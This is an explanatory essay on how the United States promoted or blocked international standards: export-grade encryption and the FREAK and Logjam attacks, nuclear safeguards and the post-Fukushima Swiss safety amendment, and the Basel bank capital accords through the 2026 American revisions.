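Web servers and browsers agree on an encryption method at the start of each connection. For years, engineers included weak, export-grade methods so that American and foreign software could communicate. After 2000 the law no longer made these methods necessary, but many programs still contained them.

In March 2015 Benjamin Beurdouche, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues described the result, an attack called FREAK, in *A Messy State of the Union*. An attacker who controls part of the network intercepts a browser's opening message and changes it to ask for export-grade RSA. The server replies with a 512-bit key. The browser should refuse the key because it never asked for one of that kind, but bugs in software from Apple, Microsoft and others led many browsers to accept it. The attacker then factors the key and can read or alter everything that follows. By 2015 the factoring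 took less than twelve hours and cost about $100 in rented computing. Many servers also reused the same key until they were restarted, so an attacker could factor it once and use it for weeks. Scans by the University of Michigan found that 36.7 percent of websites with browser-trusted certificates would still supply an export-grade key.

Two months later David Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues published a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. It targets Diffie-Hellman, another way to agree on a secret key, which also had a 512-bit export version. Most of the computation needed to break it depends only on a large prime number that many servers share. The researchers spent a week on that computation for the most popular prime, which 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used, and could then break an individual connection in about a minute. Among the million most popular websites,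 this left 7 percent of those that used encryption open to attack, again fifteen years after the export limit had ended.

These figures count the servers that an attacker could have exploited, and nobody knows how many people were actually attacked. The engineers who left obsolete code in place for fifteen years also deserve some of the blame, but that code would not have included a 512-bit option if the United States had not required one. By the time the FREAK researchers demonstrated their attack on the NSA's website, the weakness had long endangered Americans as well as foreigners.

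## Nuclear rules: safeguards against weapons and the safety of reactors

The United States has been the strongest nuclear power among its allies since 1945, and it has treated two kinds of nuclear rule very differently. *Safeguards* are inspections and accounting that show whether a country has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The United States made other countries accept safeguards in return for reactors and fuel, and nearly every country without nuclear weapons is now subject to them. O'Keefe and Belfield borrowed from this system for their AI proposals. *Reactor safety* rules are meant to prevent accidents and limit the harm they cause. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Switzerland proposed adding a stricter safety rule to a treaty, and the United States helped defeat the proposal.

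### How safeguards spread

At first the United States tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. A 1946 law barred officials from sharing it even with Britain, which had helped build the first bomb. The Soviet Union and Britain soon had bombs anyway. In 1953 Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, and the next year Congress allowed nuclear exports under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. American companies could sell reactors and fuel to a country once its government had signed a "123 agreement", promising peaceful use and accepting inspections. The United States signed dozens of these in the 1950s, including one with South Korea in 1956, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Buyers had little choice about the terms, because until the 1970s the United States was almost the only commercial supplier of enriched uranium outside the communist world.

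Inspectors work much like auditors. For each part of a plant, they check how much material is unaccounted for:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. Ordinary power reactors are fairly easy to check because their fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count. Reprocessing plants, which dissolve used fuel to extract the plutonium, are much harder to check. If a plant handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements may be off by 1 percent, 10 kilograms could go missing within the margin of error. Cameras, seals and more frequent inventory checks help, but many governments would prefer that fewer countries had such plants. They have similar worries about enrichment plants, which can make fuel for reactors or material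 for bombs.

In the 1960s the IAEA gradually took over the inspections from American officials. But these early safeguards covered only what a supplier had sold, so a country could legally run an uninspected reactor next to an inspected one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, closed this gap by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, wherever it came from.

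The treaty does not require inspections in the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. West German and Japanese companies complained that inspectors would get in their way and see their commercial secrets, while American competitors would avoid inspection. In December 1967 President Johnson responded by offering to open American civilian plants to the IAEA. The offer made the treaty look fairer but committed the United States to little, because it was voluntary and the country could exclude anything it considered important to national security.

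India never joined the treaty. In May 1974 it tested a bomb made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. After a transition period of about two years, countries without recognised nuclear weapons could get American reactors and fuel only if they had safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. The rule applied even to India's Tarapur power station, for which the United States had promised fuel in 1963. India refused, and in 1982 France agreed to supply the fuel instead, so the United States lost a customer without changing India's policy.

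To stop buyers from going elsewhere, the United States needed the other suppliers to impose the same condition. It had started what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group with six other countries in 1975. The group's first public guidelines, in 1978, required safeguards on whatever a member exported, but not on the rest of the buyer's facilities. France and West Germany, which were competing for sales, did not want to go further. The members adopted the full American condition only in 1992, after inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had been running a secret bomb programme. This was fourteen years after the American law, so the discovery in Iraq probably mattered at least as much as American pressure.

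Iraq had hidden its programme from inspectors who mostly visited the sites it declared. The discovery of illicit work in Iraq and North Korea led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, according to *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026). A country that accepts the protocol must report much more, such as its uranium mines and its production of centrifuge parts. It must also let inspectors into more places at short notice and allow them to take samples there to look for traces of undeclared work. The protocol is voluntary, but about 140 countries have brought it into force. The United States did so in 2009, again with an exception for national security.

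Safeguards count as a safety standard here because they govern how a country runs its nuclear plants. The United States spread them by requiring countries to accept them in exchange for access to nuclear supplies. This worked best once the other suppliers had agreed to impose the same condition.

### Gibbons: persuasion, inducements and threats

*The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (Gibbons, 2022) argues that American effort explains much of why some countries accepted these rules quickly and others only after decades. The United States has four main tools. The easiest to use is ordinary diplomacy, such as a message from an embassy. A personal request from the president takes more effort. The United States can also offer inducements, such as help with nuclear power, or use coercion. The tool it needs depends on how "embedded" the other country is in the American-led order. Close allies tend to join soon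 after an American diplomat asks. Countries with weaker ties need more attention or a reward. Hostile ones face coercion, which often fails.

Gibbons compared this explanation with three others, in which countries join for their own security, because they find the rules fair, or because of domestic politics. She used archives and interviews with officials to follow a handful of countries through three decisions, according to Shaw's *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony* (2022).

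| Decision | Countries studied |
| --- | --- |
| Joining the NPT | Japan, Indonesia, Egypt, Cuba |
| Extending the NPT indefinitely in 1995 | Japan, Indonesia, South Africa, Egypt |
| Adopting the Additional Protocol | Japan, Indonesia, Egypt |

Several of these countries appear more than once, which shows how the same government responded to different requests. Indonesia wanted the nuclear powers to promise progress on disarmament in return for extending the NPT in 1995. According to a summary in *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), the United States persuaded South Africa not to back Indonesia's demands, and the countries without nuclear weapons received no legally binding commitments. This is good evidence against the idea that countries support the rules because they find them fair. Egypt accepted the NPT but has rejected the Additional Protocol despite American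 efforts to persuade it.

Cuba is a more speculative case. It refused to join the NPT for more than three decades, then joined in the autumn of 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. Earlier that year John Bolton, an American official, had accused Cuba of having a biological weapons programme. Gibbons believes that Cuba joined because it feared an attack. Cuba also gave up its right to lighter inspections and held civil defence drills in the following months. Her explanation is plausible but rests mostly on timing. She has no Cuban document to prove it, though she points out that governments rarely admit to giving in.

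Her theory is harder to test on close allies. Countries count as highly embedded partly because they share American interests and values, so they might have joined quickly without any American effort. A better test is how the same ally behaves when the United States stops asking. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but ratified it only in 1976. President Nixon had little interest in the treaty, and Gibbons thinks Japan might have ratified sooner if he had pushed for it. However, Japan had its own reasons to wait. Its politicians disagreed about the treaty, and its government wanted inspection terms as good as Western Europe's.

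Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, disputed Gibbons's claim that coercion was rare. In his review for Craig and colleagues, he noted that the United States and Canada had hinted that Japan could lose its nuclear supplies if it did not ratify. Egypt and South Africa received threats too. Gibbons largely accepted the objection, replying that many of the tools were probably coercive but that the United States kept its threats against friends private. If so, the public record will make close allies' cooperation with the United States look more voluntary than it was.

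Another reviewer, Michal Onderco of Erasmus University Rotterdam, thought Gibbons had given too little credit to European governments, which did much to win votes for the 1995 extension, and she agreed. He also noted that most of her documents were American. Documents from one capital tend to exaggerate its influence, so the book probably overstates what the United States achieved alone. Still, Gibbons makes a convincing case that it did more than anyone else. She says less about the terms on which allies joined, which in several cases were not the ones the United States wanted.

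### Europe's inspectors, Japan's plutonium and India's waiver

In 1957 six Western European countries founded Euratom, which has its own nuclear inspectors. The United States wanted to encourage European integration and sell reactors, so it agreed the next year to supply Euratom and rely on those inspectors instead of sending its own. When the NPT would have replaced Euratom's inspectors with the IAEA's, Euratom's members without nuclear weapons refused. Under a compromise signed in 1973, Euratom's inspectors continued their work, and the IAEA checks their findings and conducts its own inspections.

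Euratom also avoided part of the 1978 American law, which required the president to renegotiate existing agreements so that other countries would need American consent to reprocess American fuel. The Europeans refused, but the law allowed the president to extend their exemption one year at a time, and successive presidents did so until a new agreement took effect in 1996. The United States thus exempted its largest group of allies from a condition that Congress considered important. The Europeans still accepted safeguards, but they already inspected their plants thoroughly and wanted control over who did the inspections.

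Japan won a similar argument about reprocessing. In April 1977 President Carter announced that the United States would indefinitely postpone commercial reprocessing at home and urged other countries to avoid it. Japan had just finished building a reprocessing plant at Tokai. Under its 1968 agreement with the United States, Japan could not reprocess American-supplied fuel there until both governments agreed that inspectors could safeguard it effectively.

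The Japanese government was determined to go ahead because Japan had almost no uranium or oil and hoped to use the plutonium as fuel. It also resented that Britain, France and West Germany could continue to reprocess. In September 1977 Japan and the United States agreed that the Tokai plant could process up to 99 tonnes of used fuel over two years. Japan put off building a plant to convert the plutonium for use as fuel, and joined a programme to test better ways of safeguarding Tokai. The United States renewed the permission several times, and in 1988 a new agreement gave Japan consent in advance for thirty years.

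Carter had asked of Japan only what he was willing to do at home, but giving up reprocessing was easier for the United States, which had plenty of uranium and no commercial reprocessing plant in operation. South Korea depended on American protection as much as Japan did but was allowed much less. It had promised not to enrich or reprocess in its 1972 agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*, and in 1976 American pressure made it cancel the purchase of a French reprocessing plant. The United States had good reason to be stricter with South Korea, which had been running a secret weapons programme, but South Korean officials have compared their terms with Japan's ever since.

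In India's case, the United States weakened a standard it had spent decades building. By 2005 the Bush administration wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China. It agreed to resume nuclear trade if India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards. India offered 14 of its 22 reactors. The other eight would stay uninspected, so the deal violated the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule. The group could change its position only if every member agreed. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that objected, but they gave way in September 2008 after intense American lobbying.

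Supporters of the waiver argued that India was never going to give up its bombs or join the NPT, so safeguards on 14 reactors were better than safeguards on a few. They may well have been right about India, but the group had required safeguards on everything to make countries choose between nuclear trade and uninspected plants, and the waiver let India have both. The objectors had no plan to abandon the rule until the United States asked them to, so this is a fairly clear case of a leading state suppressing a standard among its partners.

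### From the UAE's terms to Saudi Arabia's

The United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest terms of any buyer. Its 2009 agreement with the United States bans enrichment and reprocessing on its territory and requires the Additional Protocol. American officials came to call these terms the "gold standard". But the UAE had already renounced both activities in a policy published in April 2008. The United States made that policy legally binding, so it deserves only part of the credit. Taiwan later accepted similar restrictions, while Jordan refused them.

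Saudi Arabia refused them too. After years of talks, it signed a 123 agreement with the United States in July 2026 that does not require the Additional Protocol. Instead, the United States negotiated its own safeguards agreement with the kingdom, which appears to apply only at sites where the two countries work together, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). A Saudi plant built with someone else's help would come under ordinary IAEA safeguards, without the extra access that the protocol gives inspectors.

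The agreement could also allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium to as much as 20 percent. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons-grade material about 90 percent. Reaching 20 percent takes roughly nine-tenths of the effort needed to reach 90, because most of the unwanted material is removed early. The two countries must first spend two years studying whether a Saudi plant would be commercially viable. If so, one option is for the United States to build and run the plant without giving Saudi engineers direct access to the technology. If the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia could still pursue it after ten years, alone or with another country, according to Davenport, who cites The Wall Street Journal.

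Critics fear that Saudi Arabia wants more than fuel, since Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has threatened to build a bomb if Iran does. In *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), the U.S. Department of Energy says the deal meets high nonproliferation standards, and it emphasizes exports and jobs. The agreement runs for thirty years and would largely shut out foreign competitors, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In a report to Congress that the Associated Press saw, the administration complained that competitors had exploited America's earlier "inaction and indecision".

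This argument has some merit. China or Russia might sell Saudi Arabia a reactor without demanding the protocol, and the United States would then have less say over what happened. Its position is much weaker than in the 1950s, when buyers had no other supplier. Even so, the United States was the main champion of the protocol, and other buyers will cite the exception. The UAE's agreement entitles it to ask for new terms if a neighbour gets better ones. The United States stopped trying to export the standard when insisting on it might have meant losing a large contract and a strategic partnership. This does not quite count as suppression, because Saudi Arabia had been refusing the protocol all along.

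The administration sent the agreement to Congress in August 2026, and it will take effect unless Congress blocks it. President Trump has said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognised Israel, but the agreement's text contains no such condition. As of 3 December, the agreement looked likely to take effect later that month, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from a Washington research institute.

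South Korea is closer to the United States than Saudi Arabia is, but has made slower progress. Its 2015 agreement allows enrichment below 20 percent if a joint commission approves. The Korea Daily's *South Korea seeks new nuclear deal with U.S* reported that the commission had made no progress in a decade, and that Seoul wanted the same rights as Japan. In late 2025 a White House fact sheet promised to support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing, "subject to U.S. legal requirements" (quoted in International Panel on Fissile Materials, *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors*, 2025).

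Officials from the two countries discussed the matter in June 2026, but the wider talks were struggling by October. An American official said that enrichment and reprocessing would need further negotiation, and that the United States needed South Korean companies for its own nuclear expansion (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). That need gives Seoul some leverage it lacked in the 1970s, though so far it has only a promise of support and still lacks an enrichment plant.

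### The Swiss amendment

Countries adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in the 1990s in response to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. By 2015 it had 77 parties, including every country with nuclear power plants except Iran. The parties must commit to general principles, such as having an independent regulator, but need not meet particular technical standards. Every three years each party reports on its plants, and the others criticise the report. Nobody can punish a country that ignores the criticism. In 2010 Japan reported that it had implemented the convention. A year later an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. More than 160,000 people had to leave their homes.

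After the accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making IAEA safety standards and peer reviews compulsory. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) reports that the United States, China and India rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a narrower change, a new paragraph in Article 18 of the convention. It would require countries to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid "releases of radionuclides causing long-term off-site contamination". Most of the dispute was over the paragraph's second sentence, under which "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants" to identify and carry out appropriate improvements.

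Most European governments supported the text. They had long required operators to keep upgrading old reactors, and after Fukushima they demanded more. France told its state-controlled utility, Électricité de France, to build a "hardened core" of bunkered backup power and emergency cooling at each plant. Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response* put the cost at about 10 billion euros, or $13 billion, for 59 reactors. American companies planned to spend about $3 billion on around 100 reactors, mostly on portable generators and reserves of cooling water. That is roughly $220 million per reactor in France and $30 million in the United States.

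The American approach had some merit, because portable pumps and generators can stop a meltdown if workers connect them in time, and a dollar spent on them may prevent more accidents than a dollar spent on concrete. But they do less to contain radioactive material once a meltdown is under way, which was the main Swiss concern. American regulators had also disagreed among themselves about containment. In 2012 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended filters on the emergency vents of 31 reactors with designs similar to Fukushima's, to catch radioactive particles before they reached the surrounding land. The commissioners did not order the filters and dropped the idea in 2015. Under its rules, the commission can normally order changes to an existing plant only if they make the plant substantially safer and the benefit justifies the cost, a test that the Swiss text did not include.

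American officials opposed the amendment because they thought countries could improve safety under the existing convention. Dahl reported for Reuters, in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*, that they also expected ratification to take years and thought some countries would never ratify. One State Department official compared the proposal to putting a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen. According to Hibbs, opponents also argued that many old plants would have to close because modern features would be too expensive or impossible to install. Cheap natural gas was already making American plants unprofitable. Bloomberg added that American industry stood to suffer if the world came to think the United States took safety less seriously.

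The objection about delay was strong. Two-thirds of the parties would have had to adopt the amendment, and three-quarters would have had to ratify it. Governments had agreed in 2005 to amend the treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material, and that amendment came into force only in 2016. But the United States itself took until July 2015 to ratify that earlier amendment, and it was partly warning of a delay that it could have shortened. Slow ratification would also not have stopped anyone from upgrading plants in the meantime. As for the fear of closures, the text referred only to "appropriate" improvements, and the parties would still have had to decide what those were. Cost and domestic politics probably explain more of the American position than worries about procedure.

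Russia, which exported more reactors than any other country, also opposed the amendment, and Canada signalled that it would. Companies that sold reactors worried that the new rule would favour their competitors' designs, because designs differ in how they handle a melted core. Some catch it in a structure beneath the reactor vessel, while Westinghouse's AP1000 is meant to keep it inside the vessel. According to Bloomberg, China and India gave the amendment some support because most of the cost would fall on countries with older plants.

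Governments then agreed to proceed by consensus, so a determined opponent could block the text. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine ambassador who led the talks, concluded that consensus was impossible and drafted a declaration instead. The parties adopted it at a one-day conference in Vienna on 9 February 2015. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, explained in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* why his country had not forced a vote. He said the United States, China and India could have declined to ratify the amendment, and the countries most likely to accept it either had no reactors or already had similar rules.

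### What the Vienna Declaration changed

In July 2014, seven months before the Vienna conference, the European Union adopted its own directive on the same subject. The directive binds every member state, and the European Commission can take a government to court for ignoring it. The table compares the three texts.

| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration | EU directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
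| Legal force | Binding on countries that ratify | None | Binding on EU members |
| New plants | Avoid releases that cause long-term contamination | Limit such releases, and avoid early releases or ones large enough to need long-term protective measures | Avoid early releases, and large ones that would need protective measures without limits in area or time |
| Existing plants | Apply the same objectives to find and make appropriate improvements | Assess safety regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements | Use the objective as a reference for timely, reasonably practicable improvements |

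The declaration is closer to the European directive than the political fight would suggest. Both allow a government to reject an upgrade to an old plant as impractical. The main difference is that a European government may have to defend that decision in court, whereas an American one only has to explain it to other regulators. The declaration, printed in full in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), commits the parties to cover its principles in their national reports. They have kept doing so. For example, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, prepared for the review meeting of April 2026, has sections on the declaration.

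Wanner called the result a success, and the declaration took effect at once, without ratification. But France's regulator pointed out that it added nothing to countries' legal obligations. The United States could sign it without changing how it regulated any reactor. The declaration is reasonably specific about new plants, so it is not quite what Drezner called a sham standard there, but it comes close to one for existing plants.

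### Why one standard spread and the other did not

Money is part of the explanation. The IAEA spends roughly 150 million euros a year from its regular budget on safeguards worldwide, and its members share the bill. Électricité de France alone expected to spend more than sixty times as much on upgrades after Fukushima. Safeguards also burden the countries under inspection, mostly through staff time and lost privacy. For the United States, this burden is small compared with the danger of another country getting the bomb.

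The two standards also placed their burdens on different countries. The United States could spread safeguards while keeping its weapons and deciding which of its own plants to open to inspectors. The Swiss amendment would have applied fully to the American fleet of about 100 reactors, the largest in the world and one of the oldest. American officials would have had to change their cost test or defend it against a treaty obligation. A leading state that changes its own practice first may still fail to win over its allies, as Carter did at Tokai, but it is unlikely to promote a standard that it refuses to follow at home.

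Simmons's question about who suffers when others refuse a rule also helps explain the American position. A new nuclear-armed state could threaten American forces and allies anywhere. Contamination from a reactor accident falls mostly on the country where it happens and its neighbours, so Switzerland had more to fear from French and German plants than the United States did. The United States therefore had less reason to use its influence on foreign reactor safety, even before counting what the amendment might cost its own industry.

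Switzerland also lacked the leverage the United States had when it used fuel and reactors to win acceptance for safeguards. No European government could credibly withhold something the United States needed until the Americans upgraded their plants. The Swiss had to rely on argument and votes, and a treaty amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the United States proposed one standard and Switzerland the other. American safety rules have spread widely. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Spain bought American reactor designs and drew heavily on American regulations to license them. As with American accounting rules, buyers gained from copying and needed little pressure. They also adopted the leading state's level of caution along with its reactors.

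American opposition kept a stricter rule out of the treaty, but it did not make allies relax the rules they already had. The European directive remained in force, and France carried on with its hardened cores. Japan relies on the United States for its defence and built its first large reactors to American designs, yet since July 2013 it has required existing reactors to meet new safety standards before restarting. Several owners have closed reactors rather than pay for the work.

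## Bank capital rules

In the 1980s the United States did more than any other country to spread the first international rule on bank capital. Since 2023 its hesitation over the latest version has led Britain and the European Union to postpone parts of their own versions, although nobody in Washington asked them to.

A bank's *capital* is the part of its funding that it does not have to repay, mostly money from shareholders and profits it has kept. Take a bank that has lent 100 million dollars to companies:

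| What the bank owns | $ million | How the bank funds it | $ million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loans to companies | 100 | Deposits and other debts | 92 |
| | | Capital | 8 |

An 8 percent capital requirement means that a bank with 100 million in loans must fund at least 8 million of them with capital. If it has exactly 8 million in capital and borrowers fail to repay 5 million, the loans are worth 95 million and capital drops to 3 million, but the bank can still pay its depositors. If borrowers fail to repay 10 million, the bank owes more than it owns, and the remaining loss falls on depositors or on the taxpayers who guarantee them.

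Regulators adjust the calculation for risk. Under the 1988 rules, a company loan counted at full value, a home mortgage counted at half its value, and a loan to the government of a rich country did not count at all. A bank with 50 million in company loans, 40 million in mortgages and 10 million in such government bonds therefore had *risk-weighted assets* of 50 + 20 + 0 = 70 million and needed 5.6 million in capital.

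Capital costs more than debt because shareholders take the first losses. Suppose shareholders expect 15 percent a year while depositors accept 5. A bank with 8 percent capital then pays 0.08 × 15 + 0.92 × 5 = 5.8 percent for its money, while a foreign rival with 4 percent capital pays 5.4 percent. Large companies shop around over smaller differences than that, so the rival will win business. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because shareholders in a safer bank should accept a lower return. Some of it remains because governments tax debt more lightly than equity and often rescue lenders to failed banks.

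### The debt crisis and the deal with Britain

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt, and other countries soon followed. The nine largest American banks had lent developing countries nearly three times their own capital. The Reagan administration asked Congress for another $8.4 billion for the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the debtors. Many members of Congress saw this as a bailout of careless banks. Congress approved the money in 1983, but also ordered regulators to set minimum capital levels and to encourage other governments to strengthen theirs.

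American banks complained that the new minimums would make them lose business, above all to Japanese banks, which operated with much less capital and made over a third of the world's international loans by the late 1980s. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, opened talks with Britain, and three months later, on 8 January 1987, the two countries proposed a common way to measure capital. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) described the proposal as a response to growing demands from international banks. The officials hoped other countries would follow, according to the Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the US Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities and the BoE*.

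The American and British governments could encourage Japan to agree to a common standard by applying their own capital measure to any foreign bank that wanted to open or expand in New York or London, the main centres of international banking. Japanese banks would then have had to meet a standard that Japan had not helped to write.

Japan negotiated instead. In December 1987 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from twelve rich countries, published a draft based largely on the same approach, and issued the final accord in July 1988. International banks had until the end of 1992 to reach capital of 8 percent of risk-weighted assets. At least half had to be "tier 1", mainly shareholders' equity and published reserves. Countries had more freedom over the rest, which is where Japan made its main gain. Japanese banks owned many shares they had bought cheaply decades earlier, and the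 accord let banks count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on such shares as capital. For example, a bank that had paid 10 billion yen for shares now worth 50 billion could add 18 billion to its capital without raising any money.

### Shared risk or a burden on competitors?

In *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, Ethan Kapstein (1989) saw the accord as a response to a shared danger. Banks had become so international that one country's rules could no longer keep them safe, and a failure in one country could spread to others. But any regulator who acted alone would put their own country's banks at a disadvantage. A common rule let regulators make banks safer without that disadvantage. Kapstein recognised that American and British power had helped produce the accord, but he thought regulators had also come to agree on what the problem was.

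Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, disputed that the accord made everyone better off. In their account, American politicians faced voters who wanted banks to pay for their mistakes and banks that wanted to stay competitive. An international rule satisfied both by shifting part of the cost onto foreign competitors. Japan would have preferred no agreement, so the United States used its financial market power to remove the option of keeping the existing arrangement.

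The official documents give both reasons, so they do not settle the matter. The Basel Committee's *Proposals for international convergence of capital measurement and capital standards* (1987) aimed to make the banking system more stable and to remove "an important source of competitive inequality".

The timing supports Oatley and Nabors. The committee had worked on capital for several years without agreeing on a minimum, then agreed on one eleven months after the American and British announcement. The debt crisis was by then five years old, so if a shared fear of bank failures had been enough, agreement should have come sooner.

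Neither account easily explains why Japan won the right to count unrealised gains on shares towards its banks' capital. If the United States mainly wanted to burden Japanese banks, it gave away much of what it wanted. John Wagster, a finance scholar, found in 1996 that shareholders of Japanese banks had gained about 32 percent over the events that led to the accord, which would be surprising if the accord had imposed a heavy new cost on the banks. Regulators concerned only with safety would have refused the concession, because share prices tend to fall when banks most need capital. Japanese shares lost more than half their value between the end of 1989 and the summer of 1992, and much of the banks' extra capital disappeared with them. The negotiators seem to have made the concession to get Japan to agree.

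Oatley and Nabors probably better explain why the United States wanted an international rule and how it got one. Kapstein's account of shared risk better explains why Britain joined willingly and why regulators kept the rule afterwards. Among large banks in the committee's main countries, average capital rose from 9.3 percent of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996. More than 100 countries had adopted the accord by the late 1990s, as Quillin noted, even though no one could punish them for refusing. This fits Simmons's view that markets spread bank capital rules because banks gain from meeting them.

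The United States exported its bank capital standard partly for commercial reasons. Congress had already imposed the cost of capital requirements on American banks, and their complaints gave regulators a reason to seek the same rule abroad. Without the domestic requirements, the banks would have had little reason to ask for an international minimum.

### Basel II: a delay that kept rules strict

The second accord, Basel II, came out in 2004. It let large banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own statistical models, and most expected to need less capital as a result. The European Union applied it in 2007 and 2008. The United States did not issue its rule until December 2007, and it required only about a dozen of the largest banks to follow it. Those banks had to run the new calculations alongside the old ones for years, and none could rely on the new ones until 2014.

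Some American regulators had good reason to be slow to adopt Basel II. A trial calculation published in 2005 suggested that it would cut the largest banks' required capital by about 15 percent overall. Sheila Bair, who led the agency that insures American bank deposits, fought to keep an older limit on total borrowing that did not depend on banks' own risk models. The 2008 financial crisis largely proved her right, as many banks whose models had shown little risk needed rescuing.

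European governments adopted Basel II before the United States did. It was expected to make capital cheaper for their banks, so going first was an advantage. A member has much less reason to go first when a new rule will raise its banks' costs.

### The American retreat, 2023–2026

The crisis led to Basel III. Its first part, from 2010, raised the amount and quality of capital banks must hold, and the United States applied some of it more strictly than the accord required. The last part, which the committee completed in December 2017, limits how far banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own models. Under its *output floor*, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5 percent of the amount calculated with the standard formulas. If the formulas give 100 million and the bank's own model gives 50 million, the bank must use 72.5 million, and an 8 percent capital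 requirement rises from 4 million to 5.8 million.

Another piece, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), covers losses on the bonds, shares and derivatives that banks trade. Older rules measured the most a bank could lose outside the worst 1 percent of days, which reveals little about how large losses on those worst days might be. The new method averages the losses in the worst 2.5 percent of cases.

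American regulators proposed their version in July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Banks campaigned against it, including with television advertisements during football games. They argued that they had raised a great deal of capital since 2008, that some of the new charges duplicated annual stress tests, and that borrowers would bear the cost. The Federal Reserve outlined a milder plan in September 2024 but never formally issued it. After the change of administration, regulators published a third version on 19 March 2026.

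| American plan | Estimated change in required common equity |
| --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Up 16% across the large banks affected, and 19% for the very largest |
| September 2024 | Up 9% for the eight most important banks |
| March 2026 | Down 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for large regional banks and 7.8% for smaller ones |

The 2026 figures come from National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* and include changes to the surcharge on the biggest banks. All the figures are percentages of the existing requirement. For a very large bank that had to hold equity of 10 percent, the 2023 plan would have raised the requirement to about 11.9 percent, while the 2026 plan would lower it to about 9.5 percent. With other recent changes included, the total reduction in required tier 1 capital is 5.6 to 7.9 percent, depending on the type of bank, according to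 the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*.

The new plan also leaves out the output floor (Wilkes, *Europe's next chore*, 2026). That probably matters less in the United States than in Europe, because the American plan relies on standard formulas for loans anyway. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026).

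### Did Britain and the European Union wait for the United States?

The European Union and Britain had both planned to start applying the last part of Basel III in January 2025. The EU has postponed only the market-risk rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), while Britain postponed the whole part.

| Announced | Postponement | Official reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Britain: whole package to July 2025 | Time to finish the rules and help banks plan |
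| July 2024 | EU: FRTB to January 2026 | The United States had not applied it or set a clear date |
| September 2024 | Britain: whole package to January 2026 | Banks' comments and other countries' timetables |
| January 2025 | Britain: whole package to January 2027 | Uncertainty over American timing, competitiveness and growth |
| June 2025 | EU: FRTB to January 2027 | Further delays in other major jurisdictions |
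| July 2025 | Britain: trading-risk models to January 2028 | Time to coordinate across borders |
| June 2026 | EU: FRTB to start in January 2027, but with any increase in capital offset for three years | American and other differences, and fair competition |

The first British delay is the hardest to attribute. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, did not mention the United States in *Timings of Basel 3.1 implementation in the UK* (2023), and it did have many comments to work through. But its new date matched the one American regulators had proposed two months earlier, as Jones pointed out for Reuters.

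Officials were more open later. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority said it was waiting for greater clarity about American plans. The European Commission (2024), the EU's executive, gave the United States as its main example of a jurisdiction lagging behind. Britain and the EU already had detailed rules and a start date when they postponed, which strengthens the case that they were waiting. The EU's law also let the Commission postpone or temporarily adjust the FRTB, so European legislators had prepared for the chance that others would not apply it.

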